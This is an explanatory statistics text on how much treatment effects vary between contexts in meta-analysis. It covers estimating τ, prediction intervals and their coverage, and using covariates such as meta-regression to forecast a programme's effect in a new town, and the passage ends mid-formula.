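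In Honduras, researchers offered a package of assets, training and coaching to poor households chosen by lottery within each of 40 villages. About 38 households per village reported their consumption afterward. The raw estimates of the effect on consumption in each village had a variance of 0.0475 on a logarithmic scale, a standard deviation of about 22%. After the correction, the variance was 0.0075, a standard deviation (τ) of about 9%, so about 84% of the apparent variation was noise. The corrected τ is itself imprecise, with bounds from nearly zero to 24%.

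Hoshino also reanalysed data from 226 hospitals in the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin. The estimated standard deviation between hospitals of aspirin's effect on deaths within 14 days was 5 percentage points, with an interval from 0 to about 10. For death or dependency at six months, Hoshino reports a negative variance estimate, but the interval for the standard deviation reaches 9.5 points, so the data cannot rule out large differences in aspirin's effect between hospitals.

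### What can distort the estimate

The estimate of τ depends on the standard errors, which are themselves estimates, as Röver et al. point out in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (2015). If the standard errors are too small, too little noise is subtracted and the estimate of τ is too large. In the five-trial example, a true standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.06 would reduce the estimate of τ from 0.11 to 0.08. Estimates from small trials are much more sensitive to such errors. If five towns with 100 pupils each had identical true effects, and their analysts reported standard errors of 0.18 where 0.20 was correct, the expected estimate of τ² would correspond to a τ of 0.09.

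This happens in schools because pupils share teachers. If the tutored pupils in one town happen to get an excellent tutor and those in the next town a poor one, a standard error that treats pupils as independent ignores that chance difference between tutors, which then looks like a difference between towns. *How Much Do the Effects of Education and Training Programs Vary* (Weiss, Bloom and colleagues, 2016) could measure this in Tennessee's class-size experiment because 80 schools had randomly assigned both teachers and pupils to small or ordinary classes. Without allowing for teachers, τ between schools was 0.26 in mathematics and 0.23 in reading, but with teachers in the model it was 0.16 and 0.09. Differences between teachers therefore made up about 62% of the apparent variance in mathematics and 85% in reading.

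Whether to remove the teacher component depends on the decision being made. The mayor's programme would employ many tutors, whose strengths and weaknesses would largely average out, so she would want the smaller figures. A head teacher with money for one tutor would want the larger figures, which include the differences between tutors.

Selective publication can move the estimate of τ in either direction. If journals print only significant results, then with a standard error of 0.06 an estimate has to exceed about 0.12 to be published, so the first two of the five trials would be missing. The remaining three average 0.28 instead of 0.20, and the estimate of τ drops from 0.11 to 0.05. A reader would expect a larger and more dependable gain than the programme delivers. If journals instead published the high and low results but not the 0.20 in the middle, the estimate of τ would rise to 0.13.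 Holzmeister and colleagues avoid this problem by using only projects whose design rules out selective reporting.

How outcomes are measured can also make effects appear to differ between contexts. If tutoring adds five points everywhere, the effect is 0.20 standard deviations in a town where scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, and 0.25 in a town where it is 20. Weiss and colleagues therefore prefer to divide by a national or state standard deviation. Differences between states remain, because pupils take different tests and scores are more spread out in some states than in others.

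A τ from a mixed collection, like the tutoring trials that Kraft and colleagues pooled, covers differences in programmes, tests and methods of analysis as well as in places. If these sources are independent, their variances add:

τ² = τ²(population) + τ²(design) + τ²(analysis)

The mayor needs only the first of these, plus whatever variation comes from running her programme in practice.

### Measured sizes in psychology

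Psychologists have measured the population part by running the same experiment in many places. *Many Labs 2* (2018) repeated 28 published findings with protocols fixed in advance, using 125 samples totaling 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Each protocol was run on about half of the samples. Only one of the 28 effects had a τ above 0.20, and eight others had a τ near or slightly above 0.10. The Q test found significant variation for 11 effects, most of which were among the largest of the 28.

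The samples averaged 122 people, which gives a two-group comparison a standard error of about 0.18. With about 62 samples of that size per effect, the estimated τ would be 0.08 or more about one time in six even if the true effect were the same everywhere. The study is therefore better at ruling out large differences between populations than at measuring small ones. But a τ of 0.10 can matter in practice, because the median effect in the replications was only 0.15.

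Holzmeister and colleagues compared such projects with ones that varied something else. They had 70 meta-analyses of differences between populations, from 13 papers. Among the 46 that measured effects in standard deviations, the median τ was 0.06, with a range from 0 to 0.69. To study differences between designs, they used projects that randomly assigned people from the same population to different experiments on the same question. One of these, *Competition and moral behavior*, used 45 designs to test whether competition affects moral conduct, and found a Q of 181 on 44 degrees of freedom. Across 11 such meta-analyses, the median τ was 0.23.

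If we take the two medians at face value and add the variances, population differences make up only about 6% of the total. This estimate is crude because the medians come from different effects and the design figures come from two papers. But it suggests that a τ from a mixed literature can be several times too large for predicting the effect of one fixed procedure in a new population.

The evidence on differences in analysis is more limited. Holzmeister and colleagues found five hypotheses that many teams had tested on the same data, with a median H of 4.1. One value fell from 12.7 to 2.7 when they removed two results with outlying sampling variances. The method understates the variation because the teams' results are not independent. Critics also say that vague research questions led teams to answer different questions, which would make the method overstate the variation.

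Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues objected that the population figures come from populations that are too alike, and pointed to their own experiments, where H ranged from 1.7 to 9.6. In *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) conceded that multi-laboratory projects mostly sample rich Western countries. They reanalysed five effects from those experiments, in up to 11 samples, and found values of H between 1.0 and 3.2. Excluding people who failed attention checks lowered the highest value to 1.7. They set aside the largest claimed values because each came from only two samples.

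Part of the fall in H after the exclusions comes from having fewer participants. The exclusions cut the number from 6,438 to 4,037, which makes each standard error larger and lowers H even if τ doesn't change. For the effect of framing on people's choices, the smaller sample alone would have lowered H from 3.0 to about 2.5. H actually fell to 1.6, so attention does seem to account for some of the difference between samples.

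### Measured sizes in education

For the mayor, the closest evidence is the work of Weiss and colleagues, who reanalysed 15 large American trials of education and training programmes. Each trial had assigned individuals at random within sites, and the number of sites ran from 9 to almost 300. Some of the results:

| Programme and outcome | Sites | Average effect | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-school reading course, reading score | 25 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
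| Charter middle schools, reading score after one year | 29 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Charter middle schools, reading score after two years | 29 | −0.07 | 0.16 |
| New York small high schools, pupils on track after one year | about 85 | 10.3 points | 15.3 points |
| New York small high schools, graduation on time | about 85 | 6.7 points | 11.5 points |

The first two rows have the same average effect but very different values of τ. The reading course had little effect anywhere, whereas some charter schools helped their pupils and others set them back. If the effects of New York's small schools follow a bell curve with the mean and τ shown, about a quarter of those schools left their pupils less likely to be on track than other schools would have.

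Weiss and colleagues also report that Career Academies, which combine academic and vocational courses within a high school, raised later earnings by about $1,900 a year with no detectable variation between sites. They take this as a sign of consistent benefits, but with only nine sites, the trial could easily have missed real differences. They acknowledge that many of their estimates of τ are probably imprecise and that common software gave no confidence intervals for them.

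Weiss and colleagues suggest that τ could be 0.04 for one programme and 0.16 for another because the contrast between what pupils get with a programme and what they would get without it varies more from place to place for some programmes than for others. The after-school reading course followed a detailed script, and its pupils spent the rest of the day in the same schools as the control group. A related mathematics course added 48 hours a year to the 173 pupils would have had anyway. Charter schools follow no common curriculum and replace the whole school day, so both what their pupils get and what they would otherwise get vary from place to place. By this reasoning, a scripted tutoring programme of a few hours a week should have a τ nearer the low end of the range, and a loosely specified one should have a higher τ. Weiss and colleagues formed these hypotheses partly after seeing the results,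 and illustrate each with an example or two. The mayor could use them to choose a prior for τ, but they shouldn't replace an estimate from towns that ran her programme.

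## Combining the two parts into a prediction interval

In the example of five towns that tried the mayor's programme, the average effect was 0.20 and the estimated τ was 0.11. A statistician can combine these figures with the estimation standard error to get a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the true effect in her town with a stated probability, usually 95%. Higgins and colleagues proposed the standard formula in 2009:

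μ̂ ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

Here μ̂ is the estimated average effect, and the square root is the estimated typical forecast error. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of trials. This distribution looks like a bell curve with heavier tails, which get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease.

For the five trials, SE² is 0.01625/5 = 0.00325 and τ² is 0.01265. The square root of their sum, 0.0159, is 0.126. With 3 degrees of freedom, t is 3.18, so the prediction interval is 0.20 ± 0.40, or −0.20 to 0.60. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.057, or 0.09 to 0.31. The mayor could be fairly sure from the confidence interval that the programme works on average, but the prediction interval includes negative effects on her pupils.

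The same t-distribution, with 3 degrees of freedom, gives the chance of a positive effect in the mayor's town. Zero lies 0.20/0.126 = 1.59 typical errors below the forecast, and the chance that a value from this distribution is above −1.59 is about 0.89. If the programme is worth its cost only when pupils gain at least 0.10, the chance that it is worth its cost is about 0.76.

### What makes the interval so wide

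If the statistician knew both the average and τ exactly, the interval would be 0.20 ± 0.22. Allowing for error in the average widens it only to ± 0.25. Using 3.18 instead of 1.96 as the multiplier, to allow for not knowing τ exactly, widens it further to ± 0.40.

The table shows what would happen if more trials, or fewer, had the same average and the same spread.

| Trials | Multiplier t | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | Chance of a positive effect |
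|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.71 | 0.06 to 0.34 | −1.51 to 1.91 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 3.18 | 0.09 to 0.31 | −0.20 to 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 0.12 to 0.28 | −0.08 to 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 2.10 | 0.14 to 0.26 | −0.04 to 0.44 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 1.97 | 0.18 to 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.42 | 0.96 |

The mayor learns almost nothing from three trials, since no school programme has an effect anywhere near 1.9 standard deviations. Adding trials beyond 20 hardly narrows the prediction interval.

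The choice of K − 2 is a compromise. If researchers could observe the true effects, they would have K − 1 degrees of freedom, having used one to estimate the average. They only have noisy estimates, so something lower seems reasonable, and earlier writers had suggested K − 1, K − 2 or K − 4 for the related problem of a range for the average. Higgins and colleagues took K − 2, which still works with as few as three trials. Matrai, Koi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, write that the choice has no convincing theoretical basis. They also found that the defaults in statistical software differ. Stata's main meta-analysis command and SPSS use K − 2 degrees of freedom, but metafor, a popular R package, used the ordinary bell curve and its multiplier of 1.96. With its default settings, that package would give −0.05 to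 0.45 for the five trials.

(The confidence interval has a similar problem. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *Methods to calculate uncertainty in the estimated overall effect size*, reviewed 15 ways of calculating one and report that the usual version, with 1.96, often contains the true average much less than 95% of the time when trials are few or τ is large. A better method, due to Hartung and Knapp and to Sidik and Jonkman, uses K − 1 degrees of freedom and gives 0.04 to 0.36 for the five trials.)

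### Why the formula covers too little

The 2009 formula uses a single estimate of τ as if it were the true value, and relies on the multiplier to make up for any error. But the multiplier depends only on the number of trials, not on how precisely they estimate τ. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that the approximation is sound only when there are many trials and τ is large.

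The formula does worst when a few trials happen to agree. Suppose the five estimates had been 0.12, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.28. They differ slightly less than we would expect from sampling error alone, so the estimate of τ is zero and the prediction interval is only 0.11 to 0.29. But five trials of this size give a zero estimate about one time in ten even when the true τ is 0.10. In those cases, the formula's interval contains the effect in a new town only about 55% of the time.

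Over all possible sets of five such trials, with a true τ of 0.10, the formula's 95% interval contains the new effect about 92% of the time. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval contains it only about 83% of the time.

### Drawing τ, then the average, then the new effect

The repair is to consider every value of τ that fits the trials, each in proportion to how well it fits. Noma and Schwarzer do this by simulation. For the original five trials, with estimates from 0.05 to 0.35, the steps are:

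1. Draw a value of τ. The computer draws a random number from the chi-square distribution that gave the earlier range for τ. It divides 0.065, the sum of squared distances from the mean, by that number and subtracts σ², which is 0.0036. The result is a plausible τ². A draw of 3.4 gives a τ of 0.12, a draw of 10 gives 0.05 and a draw of 0.7 gives 0.30. If the result is negative, τ is set to zero.
2. Draw an average effect that is plausible for that τ, from a bell curve centred on 0.20 with variance (τ² + σ²)/5. The standard deviation of this curve is 0.04 if τ is 0.05 and 0.14 if τ is 0.30.
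3. Draw the effect in a new town from a bell curve with that average and that τ.

The computer repeats the three steps thousands of times and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the new effects. The range of the remaining effects is the 95% prediction interval.

Trials of unequal size complicate only the first two steps. Cochran's Q is then distributed as a weighted sum of chi-square variables, with weights that depend on τ, so the computer has to search for the τ that corresponds to each random draw and recalculate the weighted average of the trials for that τ.

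The collection of values from the first step is a *confidence distribution*. It resembles a Bayesian posterior distribution for τ but does not require a prior. Its middle 95% is a 95% confidence interval for τ, and its middle 80% is an 80% interval.

For the original five trials, this method gives about −0.17 to 0.57, slightly narrower than the formula's interval. For the five trials that agreed, it gives about 0.05 to 0.35, instead of 0.11 to 0.29. The interval is wider because the simulation includes values of τ such as 0.10, which are compatible with those trials even though the best single estimate of τ is zero.

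Nagashima and colleagues had already published a version of this method, which other authors call the *parametric bootstrap*. It draws τ in the same way, but for the average it uses a t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom instead of a bell curve that depends on the τ just drawn.

Kronthaler and Held change the second step more radically, using Edgington's method from 1972. For any candidate value of the average effect, each trial has a p-value, the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one if the candidate were correct. If it is correct, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the sum of the p-values has a known distribution. Candidates that make the sum improbably high or low get little confidence. This method lets the range be lopsided when the trials are, whereas the range from the 2009 formula always extends equally far on both sides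 of the average.

Kronthaler and Held apply their method to seven trials of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with covid-19. The estimate of τ² was 0.03, in units of the log odds ratio for death, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 2.13. The chance that the drugs would do nothing or cause harm in a new setting is about 9% by the 2009 formula, 14% by the parametric bootstrap, and 26% by Kronthaler and Held's full method. Part of the difference comes from the estimate of the average effect, which was −0.18 with Edgington's method and −0.36 in a conventional analysis. The Edgington estimate moved closer to the result of the largest trial when they gave more weight to precise trials.

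The table compares the 2009 formula with the parametric bootstrap on four meta-analyses. Nagashima and colleagues calculated the intervals for the first three, and Noma and Schwarzer calculated those for the last.

| Meta-analysis | Trials | Confidence interval | 2009 formula | Parametric bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants for fibromyalgia pain | 22 | −0.55 to −0.30 | −0.84 to −0.02 | −0.89 to 0.02 |
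| Task switching and eating disorders | 14 | 0.19 to 0.53 | −0.02 to 0.74 | −0.13 to 0.85 |
| Blood-pressure drug (invented data) | 10 | −0.48 to −0.18 | −0.76 to 0.09 | −0.88 to 0.23 |
| Intravenous iron for heart failure (risk ratio; 1 means no effect) | 6 | 0.71 to 0.94 | 0.58 to 1.14 | 0.49 to 1.19 |

In the first row, the choice of method affects the conclusion. Riley and colleagues used the 2009 formula to conclude that antidepressants would reduce pain in at least 95% of settings. The bootstrap moves the upper end of the interval from just below zero to just above it. A doctor probably shouldn't make much of this small change, because the drugs almost certainly help in most clinics either way.

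A Bayesian analysis also averages over values of τ. For the studies of eating disorders, Higgins and colleagues got an interval of −0.12 to 0.84 with a prior that treated all positive values of τ as equally plausible, which is close to the bootstrap interval. Another common prior gave −0.008 to 0.73, which is close to the formula's interval. Even with 14 studies, then, the choice of prior can matter as much as the choice between the formula and the bootstrap.

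### Coverage in simulations

Statisticians test these methods on artificial data, where they know the true effects. They choose an average effect and a τ, draw true effects for K trials, add sampling error, and calculate the interval. Then they draw one more true effect and check whether the interval contains it. They repeat this thousands of times, and the coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the new effect.

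Nagashima and colleagues ran 25,000 repetitions for each combination of settings. In one set of simulations, the trials differed widely in precision, K ran from 3 to 25, and τ² ran from 0.01 to 0.5 on the log odds scale. The 2009 formula had coverage of about 90%. Variants of it with a better standard error for the average did well when τ was large, but one fell as low as 84% when τ² was 0.01. The bootstrap's coverage was close to 95% in almost all settings, and its lowest value in this set was 93.6%, with three trials and the smallest τ. The bootstrap also did well in other simulations, where one trial was ten times as precise as the rest or the outcomes were simple counts of recoveries. Nagashima and colleagues conclude that the 2009 formula is valid only with 25 trials or more.

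Noma and Schwarzer ran simulations of 4 to 20 trials with 5,000 repetitions. Their intervals were slightly wider than the bootstrap's, with coverage that was generally equal or slightly higher and went above 95% in some settings with few trials and a small τ. This is a favourable test, because Noma helped develop both methods and the simulated data follow the model that both assume.

Kronthaler and Held provide a more independent check of the bootstrap. They varied the number of trials from 3 to 50, the share of variance due to real differences from 0 to 90%, and the number of unusually large trials. They ran 4,000 repetitions per setting and drew 10,000 new effects in each. When real differences made up 30% or 60% of the variance, the 2009 formula covered more than 95% of new effects with three trials and less than 95% with 5 to 50. The bootstrap and their own full method both covered close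 to 95%. A version of their method that used a single estimate of τ often covered less than 80% with three trials, so accounting for the uncertainty in τ matters more than exactly how the average is drawn.

Coverage is an average over many sets of trials, so a single interval may contain more or less than 95% of the possible true effects. Matrai and colleagues studied this variation by simulating 3,024 combinations of trial size, number of trials, τ and shape of the distribution. In two typical settings with five trials, 60–70% of the bootstrap intervals contained more than 99% of the possible true effects. A minority contained only 20–60%, which brought the average down to about 95%.

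If the true τ is 0.10 and the mayor uses the 2009 formula on five trials, about 57% of the intervals she might get would contain the effects of more than 99% of towns, and about 15% would contain the effects of fewer than 80%. She can't tell which kind she has, so it is wrong to say that 95% of towns have effects between −0.20 and 0.60. Her interval is likely to be wider than it needs to be, with a small risk that it is much too narrow.

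Someone who wants more assurance can use a *tolerance interval* instead. It aims to contain, for example, at least 80% of the true effects with 95% confidence. Matrai and colleagues think it often suits the question better, but meta-analysts rarely use it.

### When effects do not follow a bell curve

Every interval above assumes that true effects are normally distributed across contexts. A normal distribution is easy to justify for the sampling errors, because each trial's estimate is an average over many people. A similar argument applies to the true effects only if the differences between towns are the sum of many small, independent influences, and five trials can't show whether they are.

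If we assume nothing about the shape of the distribution of true effects, Chebyshev's theorem guarantees only that at least 95% of them lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the average. With an average of 0.20 and a τ of 0.11, this range is −0.30 to 0.70, even if both figures are exact. If the true effects followed a bell curve, the range would be only −0.02 to 0.42. Higgins and colleagues mention the theorem but call such intervals impractically wide.

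Moderate departures from a bell curve reduce average coverage only slightly. In Kronthaler and Held's simulations, coverage fell slightly when the true effects were skewed to the left. Matrai and colleagues tried skewed and two-humped distributions and found much the same coverage as with a bell curve. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution for the studies of eating disorders, the Bayesian interval changed only from [−0.12, 0.84] to [−0.16, 0.89].

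Average coverage doesn't show which side the misses fall on. Suppose tutoring raises scores by 0.23 in nine towns out of ten and lowers them by 0.07 in the tenth, perhaps because it replaces good lessons there. The average effect is 0.20 and τ is 0.09. A statistician who knew both figures exactly and assumed a bell curve would give a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.38. It contains the effect in 90% of towns, which is close to 95%, but the programme does harm in every town outside the interval. The chance of harm is 10%, but the bell curve implies about 1%. Kronthaler and Held's method would not fully solve this, because it allows a lopsided distribution only for the average effect and still draws the new effect from a bell curve.

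Another approach doesn't assume that the true effects follow a bell curve. Wang and Lee's ensemble method moves each estimate toward the average, so that the spread of the adjusted estimates matches τ, and then takes the interval directly from them. The estimates from the five trials become 0.07, 0.11, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.33. The interval can't extend beyond the lowest and highest of these, and it shrinks to a single point when the estimated τ is zero. Matrai and colleagues found that its coverage is far too low when there are few trials. More flexible models let the data determine the shape of the distribution, but Higgins and colleagues warn that the resulting predictions can depend heavily on the particular studies in the analysis.

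### What happens to published conclusions

IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, calculated prediction intervals for published medical evidence. They took the first suitable meta-analysis from each Cochrane review of a treatment published from 2009 to 2013, which gave them 3,263. In 920 of these, the average effect was statistically significant, and in 479 of the 920 the estimated variation between trials was above zero. Two figures from the paper refer to those 479:

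- In 347 of them, or 72.4%, the 95% prediction interval included zero effect.
- In 97 of them, or 20.3%, the interval also included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction. If the average treatment doubled the odds of recovery, for example, the interval included a treatment that halves them.

Neither the 72.4% nor the 20.3% is the share of treatments that fail, or the share of clinics where a treatment fails. For example, with the K − 1 degrees of freedom that IntHout and colleagues use, the interval for the five tutoring trials is −0.15 to 0.55. The trials would therefore count towards the 72.4% but not the 20.3%, although the chance that tutoring does harm in a new town is only about 9%.

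The share of intervals that include zero rises as the trials differ more. It was 28% when I² was below 30%, 74% when I² was between 30% and 60%, and 98% above that. For the 441 significant meta-analyses with an estimate of zero variation, 75% of the intervals included zero when IntHout and colleagues assumed a modest I² of 20%.

Other collections of meta-analyses give similar results. IntHout and colleagues cite a study by Graham and Moran of 50 significant meta-analyses in critical care, where 64% of the prediction intervals included zero. Matrai and colleagues cite a study by Siemens and others of 261 significant meta-analyses about patients with advanced cancer, where 75% of the intervals included zero and 38% included the opposite effect.

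It is unclear how much of this is real variation between settings and how much is uncertainty about τ. Matrai and colleagues attribute it to the small number of trials, a median of four in the Cochrane data, since most intervals from so few trials are wider than they need to be. That must explain part of it, but it doesn't fully fit the Cochrane data, where the share of intervals that included zero was about the same in meta-analyses with more than six trials (74%) as in those with six or fewer (69%). However, larger meta-analyses can also detect smaller average effects, and a smaller average effect needs less variation for the interval to reach zero, so the two influences may cancel out. The safest reading is that a significant average effect from a few trials with differing results usually can't rule out a setting where the treatment does nothing.

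### How readers confuse the two ranges

Experiments suggest that people mistake a precisely estimated average for a predictable outcome. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*, showed people the results of a treatment with either a confidence interval for each group's mean or a much wider prediction interval for individual outcomes. People who saw the confidence intervals were willing to pay more for the treatment and overestimated its effect. In a second experiment, readers who saw only the uncertainty about the mean also underestimated how much individual outcomes vary.

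People with professional training also make this mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw only the uncertainty about the mean tended to overestimate the treatment's effect, while those who also saw the spread of outcomes judged the results more accurately.

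Both papers are about individual people's outcomes, not about contexts. In the tutoring example, their readers would mistakenly think that nearly every tutored pupil outscores an untutored one, because the average gain of 0.20 is well established. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen tutored pupil outscores a randomly chosen untutored one only about 56% of the time. Neither paper tested the mayor's possible mistake, which is about τ. Readers probably make the same error there, since in both cases they see a narrow range around an average and no sign of the wider spread. But the experiments can't show how large the error would be, or whether a prediction interval for a new town would correct it.

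## How covariates reduce the intrinsic part

The forecast so far doesn't use what the mayor knows about her own town, such as how many pupils are behind in reading and how large the classes are. If tutoring helps more in some kinds of town than in others, she can base her forecast on towns like hers, where its effects should vary less than they do across all towns.

### Splitting the spread of true effects

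In the earlier example, the average effect is 0.20 and τ is 0.10. Suppose half of all towns have many pupils who are behind in reading, and the true effect averages 0.277 in those towns and 0.123 in the rest. Each average is 0.077 from 0.20, so the variance between the halves is 0.077², or about 0.006. Within each half, effects have a standard deviation of 0.063, so the variance is 0.063², or about 0.004. The two variances add up to 0.010, which is τ².

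The general rule is the *law of total variance*. Write X for a context's covariates and m(X) for the average true effect among contexts that share them. Then

Var(θ) = Var(m(X)) + E[Var(θ given X)]

where E stands for the average over contexts. To see why, write a context's effect as θ = m(X) + u, so that u is whatever the covariates miss. Among contexts with the same covariates u averages zero, which makes it uncorrelated with m(X), and the variances of uncorrelated quantities add.

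The distribution of true effects among contexts with the same covariates is the *conditional effect distribution*. It has mean m(X) and standard deviation τₓ. If the mayor's town has many pupils behind in reading, her forecast is 0.277 and the standard deviation is 0.063. The law of total variance only fixes the average of the conditional variances. The standard deviation could be 0.03 in half of the towns and 0.084 in the other half, which also gives an average variance of 0.004, and it would then matter a lot to the mayor which half her town was in. The usual models assume a single τₓ because there are rarely enough contexts to estimate several.

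### Which covariates help

Plenty of characteristics predict test scores and are useless for predicting what tutoring adds to them. Tipton and Mamakos (2023), in *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects*, set this out with one equation for each condition. With a single covariate x, such as family income, they are

score without a tutor = a₀ + b₀x

score with a tutor = a₁ + b₁x

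and subtracting gives the effect, (a₁ − a₀) + (b₁ − b₀)x. If richer pupils score higher by the same amount with and without a tutor, b₁ equals b₀ and income drops out. Only a covariate with different slopes, a *moderator*, can explain why effects differ.

A covariate that predicts scores but not the effect makes each trial's estimate more precise, as extra pupils would. With 20 trials, that hardly improves the mayor's forecast.

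A moderator also has to differ between towns. Pupils' sex would explain none of τ² if every town had equal numbers of girls and boys.

### Adjusting for who the people are

Suppose pupils behind in reading gain 0.35 from tutoring and other pupils gain 0.10, wherever they live. A town with 40% of its pupils behind then gains 0.20 on average, and a town with 60% behind gains 0.25. A researcher who has pupils' records from a trial in the first town can forecast the effect in the second by *reweighting*, which here means giving each pupil who is behind a weight of 60/40 and each other pupil a weight of 40/60. The researcher could instead model how the effect depends on reading level, predict an effect for every pupil in the second town, and average the predictions. With only two groups of pupils, the two methods give the same answer.

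Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies more heavily on some pupils than on others. Here the standard error rises from 0.060 to 0.065, and it would rise much more if few pupils in the trial resembled those in the target. Tipton and Mamakos observe that researchers seldom discuss this loss of precision, since causal studies concentrate on removing bias. Even when reweighting removes the bias, the reweighted estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the unweighted one.

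Both methods assume that two pupils with the same recorded characteristics gain the same on average in any town. The mayor's analyst can test this against the measured τ. If the share of pupils who are behind has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across towns, differences in that share make effects vary with a standard deviation of only 0.025, which explains about 6% of the variance when τ² is 0.010. The rest comes from other characteristics of the pupils or from the towns themselves.

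### Regressing effects on features of the context

*Meta-regression* is a direct way to look for the differences between towns. It fits a line through the trials' estimates, with a feature of the context on the horizontal axis. Here are the five trials from earlier, each with a standard error of 0.06 and an invented share of pupils behind in reading.

| Pupils behind in reading | Estimated effect | Effect on the fitted line |
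|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The line rises by 0.10 for every 10 points. The squared distances from it sum to 0.025, compared with 0.065 around the plain average. We divide by 3 this time, because fitting the line means estimating two coefficients, and get 0.0083. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.0036 leaves 0.0047, so τₓ is about 0.07, compared with a τ of 0.11 without the covariate. The covariate seems to account for 63% of τ².

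Five towns are too few to trust this result. A covariate unrelated to the effect would fit them this well about one time in nine, and the 95% range for τₓ is 0 to 0.33.

If pupils gain what they did in the reweighting example, the slope is also four times as steep as the mix of pupils could make it. Something else about towns with many weak readers must also raise the effect, perhaps that their schools give these pupils little extra help to begin with. The mayor can use the line to predict her effect without knowing what that other factor is, provided the same association holds in her town. She couldn't use it to conclude that her effect would rise if weaker pupils moved in. Features of places can matter more than features of people. In Dehejia and colleagues' census data, context-level covariates reduced prediction errors more than individual-level ones did.

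How people fare without the programme may help predict its effect, since a programme may do most where things are worst. But using the control group's mean as the covariate creates a spurious negative relationship, as de Chaisemartin and Deeb explain, because the researcher also subtracts that mean to get the estimated effect. If the untreated pupils in one town happen to do badly on the day, the town appears both worse off and more responsive to tutoring. Suppose there are many sites with 18 untreated pupils each, the true untreated means have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the effect is unrelated to those means. The regression would still find a slope of about −0.7.

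De Chaisemartin and Deeb correct for this in the French job-counselling experiment and still find that both programmes raised employment more in offices where fewer people would have found work without them. This link came mainly from the part of the untreated employment rate that job seekers' recorded characteristics did not predict, so adjusting only for those characteristics would have missed most of it. For an office outside the experiment, they suggest using the employment rate of earlier cohorts in place of the untreated rate.

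### The penalty for distance

Now take 20 trials, again with σ at 0.06 and τ at 0.10, and a covariate that accounts for 60% of τ². The remaining variance is 0.004, so τₓ is 0.063. Let the covariate be the share of pupils behind in reading, with an average of 40% in the 20 towns and a standard deviation of 10 points. It is convenient to write z for a town's distance from that average in standard deviations, so a town with 60% behind has a z of 2. The forecast for a town is then

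â + b̂z

where â is the average of the 20 estimates and b̂ is the slope, here 0.077 per standard deviation.

The estimates scatter around the true line with a variance of τₓ² + σ², which is 0.0076. Averaging K of them gives â a variance of (τₓ² + σ²)/K. The slope is Σzⱼθ̂ⱼ/Σzⱼ², and because Σzⱼ² equals K in these units, b̂ has the same variance as â. Their errors are uncorrelated, since the zⱼ average zero. An error in the slope moves the forecast by z times as much, so its variance counts z² times, and

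Var(forecast error) = τₓ² + (τₓ² + σ²)/K × (1 + z²)

The factor 1 + z² is the *distance penalty*. The table shows its effect for K = 20, and what would happen if the mayor ignored the covariate and forecast 0.20 for every town.

| Pupils behind in the target town | z | Forecast | Typical error with the covariate | Typical error of forecasting 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
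| 50% | 1 | 0.28 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 60% | 2 | 0.35 | 0.077 | 0.168 |

In a town with the average share of weak readers, the covariate leaves the forecast at 0.20. Knowing that the town is ordinary still lowers the typical error from 0.103 to 0.066, because the earlier figure was an average over ordinary and unusual towns. In a town two standard deviations from the average, the covariate more than halves the error, despite the penalty. The penalty shrinks as trials accumulate, and with 200 trials the error of 0.077 would be 0.065.

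Tipton and Mamakos derive the same expression for a single trial with n₁ treated and n₀ untreated units, where the aim is to predict the effect on one further unit, such as a pupil or a school:

squared prediction error = (σ₀²/n₀ + σ₁²/n₁) × (1 + x′Σ⁻¹x) + τₓ²

The first bracket is the variance of the estimated average effect, so it corresponds to (τₓ² + σ²)/K. The term x′Σ⁻¹x extends z² to several covariates, where x lists the unit's distances from the averages and Σ contains the covariates' variances and covariances. For individual people, we can't determine the last term from a trial, so Tipton and Mamakos suggest trying a range of values. But the mayor's analyst can calculate τₓ by subtraction, using an estimate of each town's average effect.

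With several covariates, predictions are less accurate for towns with unusual combinations of values. Suppose the share of weak readers and the share of poor families have a correlation of 0.8 across towns. For a town one standard deviation above average on both, x′Σ⁻¹x is 1.1. For a town one standard deviation above average on weak readers and one below on poor families, it is 10. If the two covariates together leave τₓ at 0.063, the typical error with 20 trials is 0.069 for the first town and 0.090 for the second. The second town's error is larger because the trials contain hardly any towns like it, even though neither of its values is unusual alone.

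### What each covariate costs

For target towns that resemble the reference towns, z² averages 1, so each covariate adds one more (τₓ² + σ²)/K to the error variance. Tipton and Mamakos use this rule for planning. It holds when there are many contexts for each covariate. With few, the analyst also has to work out from the same few towns how the covariates vary together, and the cost climbs faster. If p covariates follow bell curves, the average variance of the estimated forecast is τₓ² + σ² multiplied by

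1/K + (1 + 1/K) × p/(K − p − 2)

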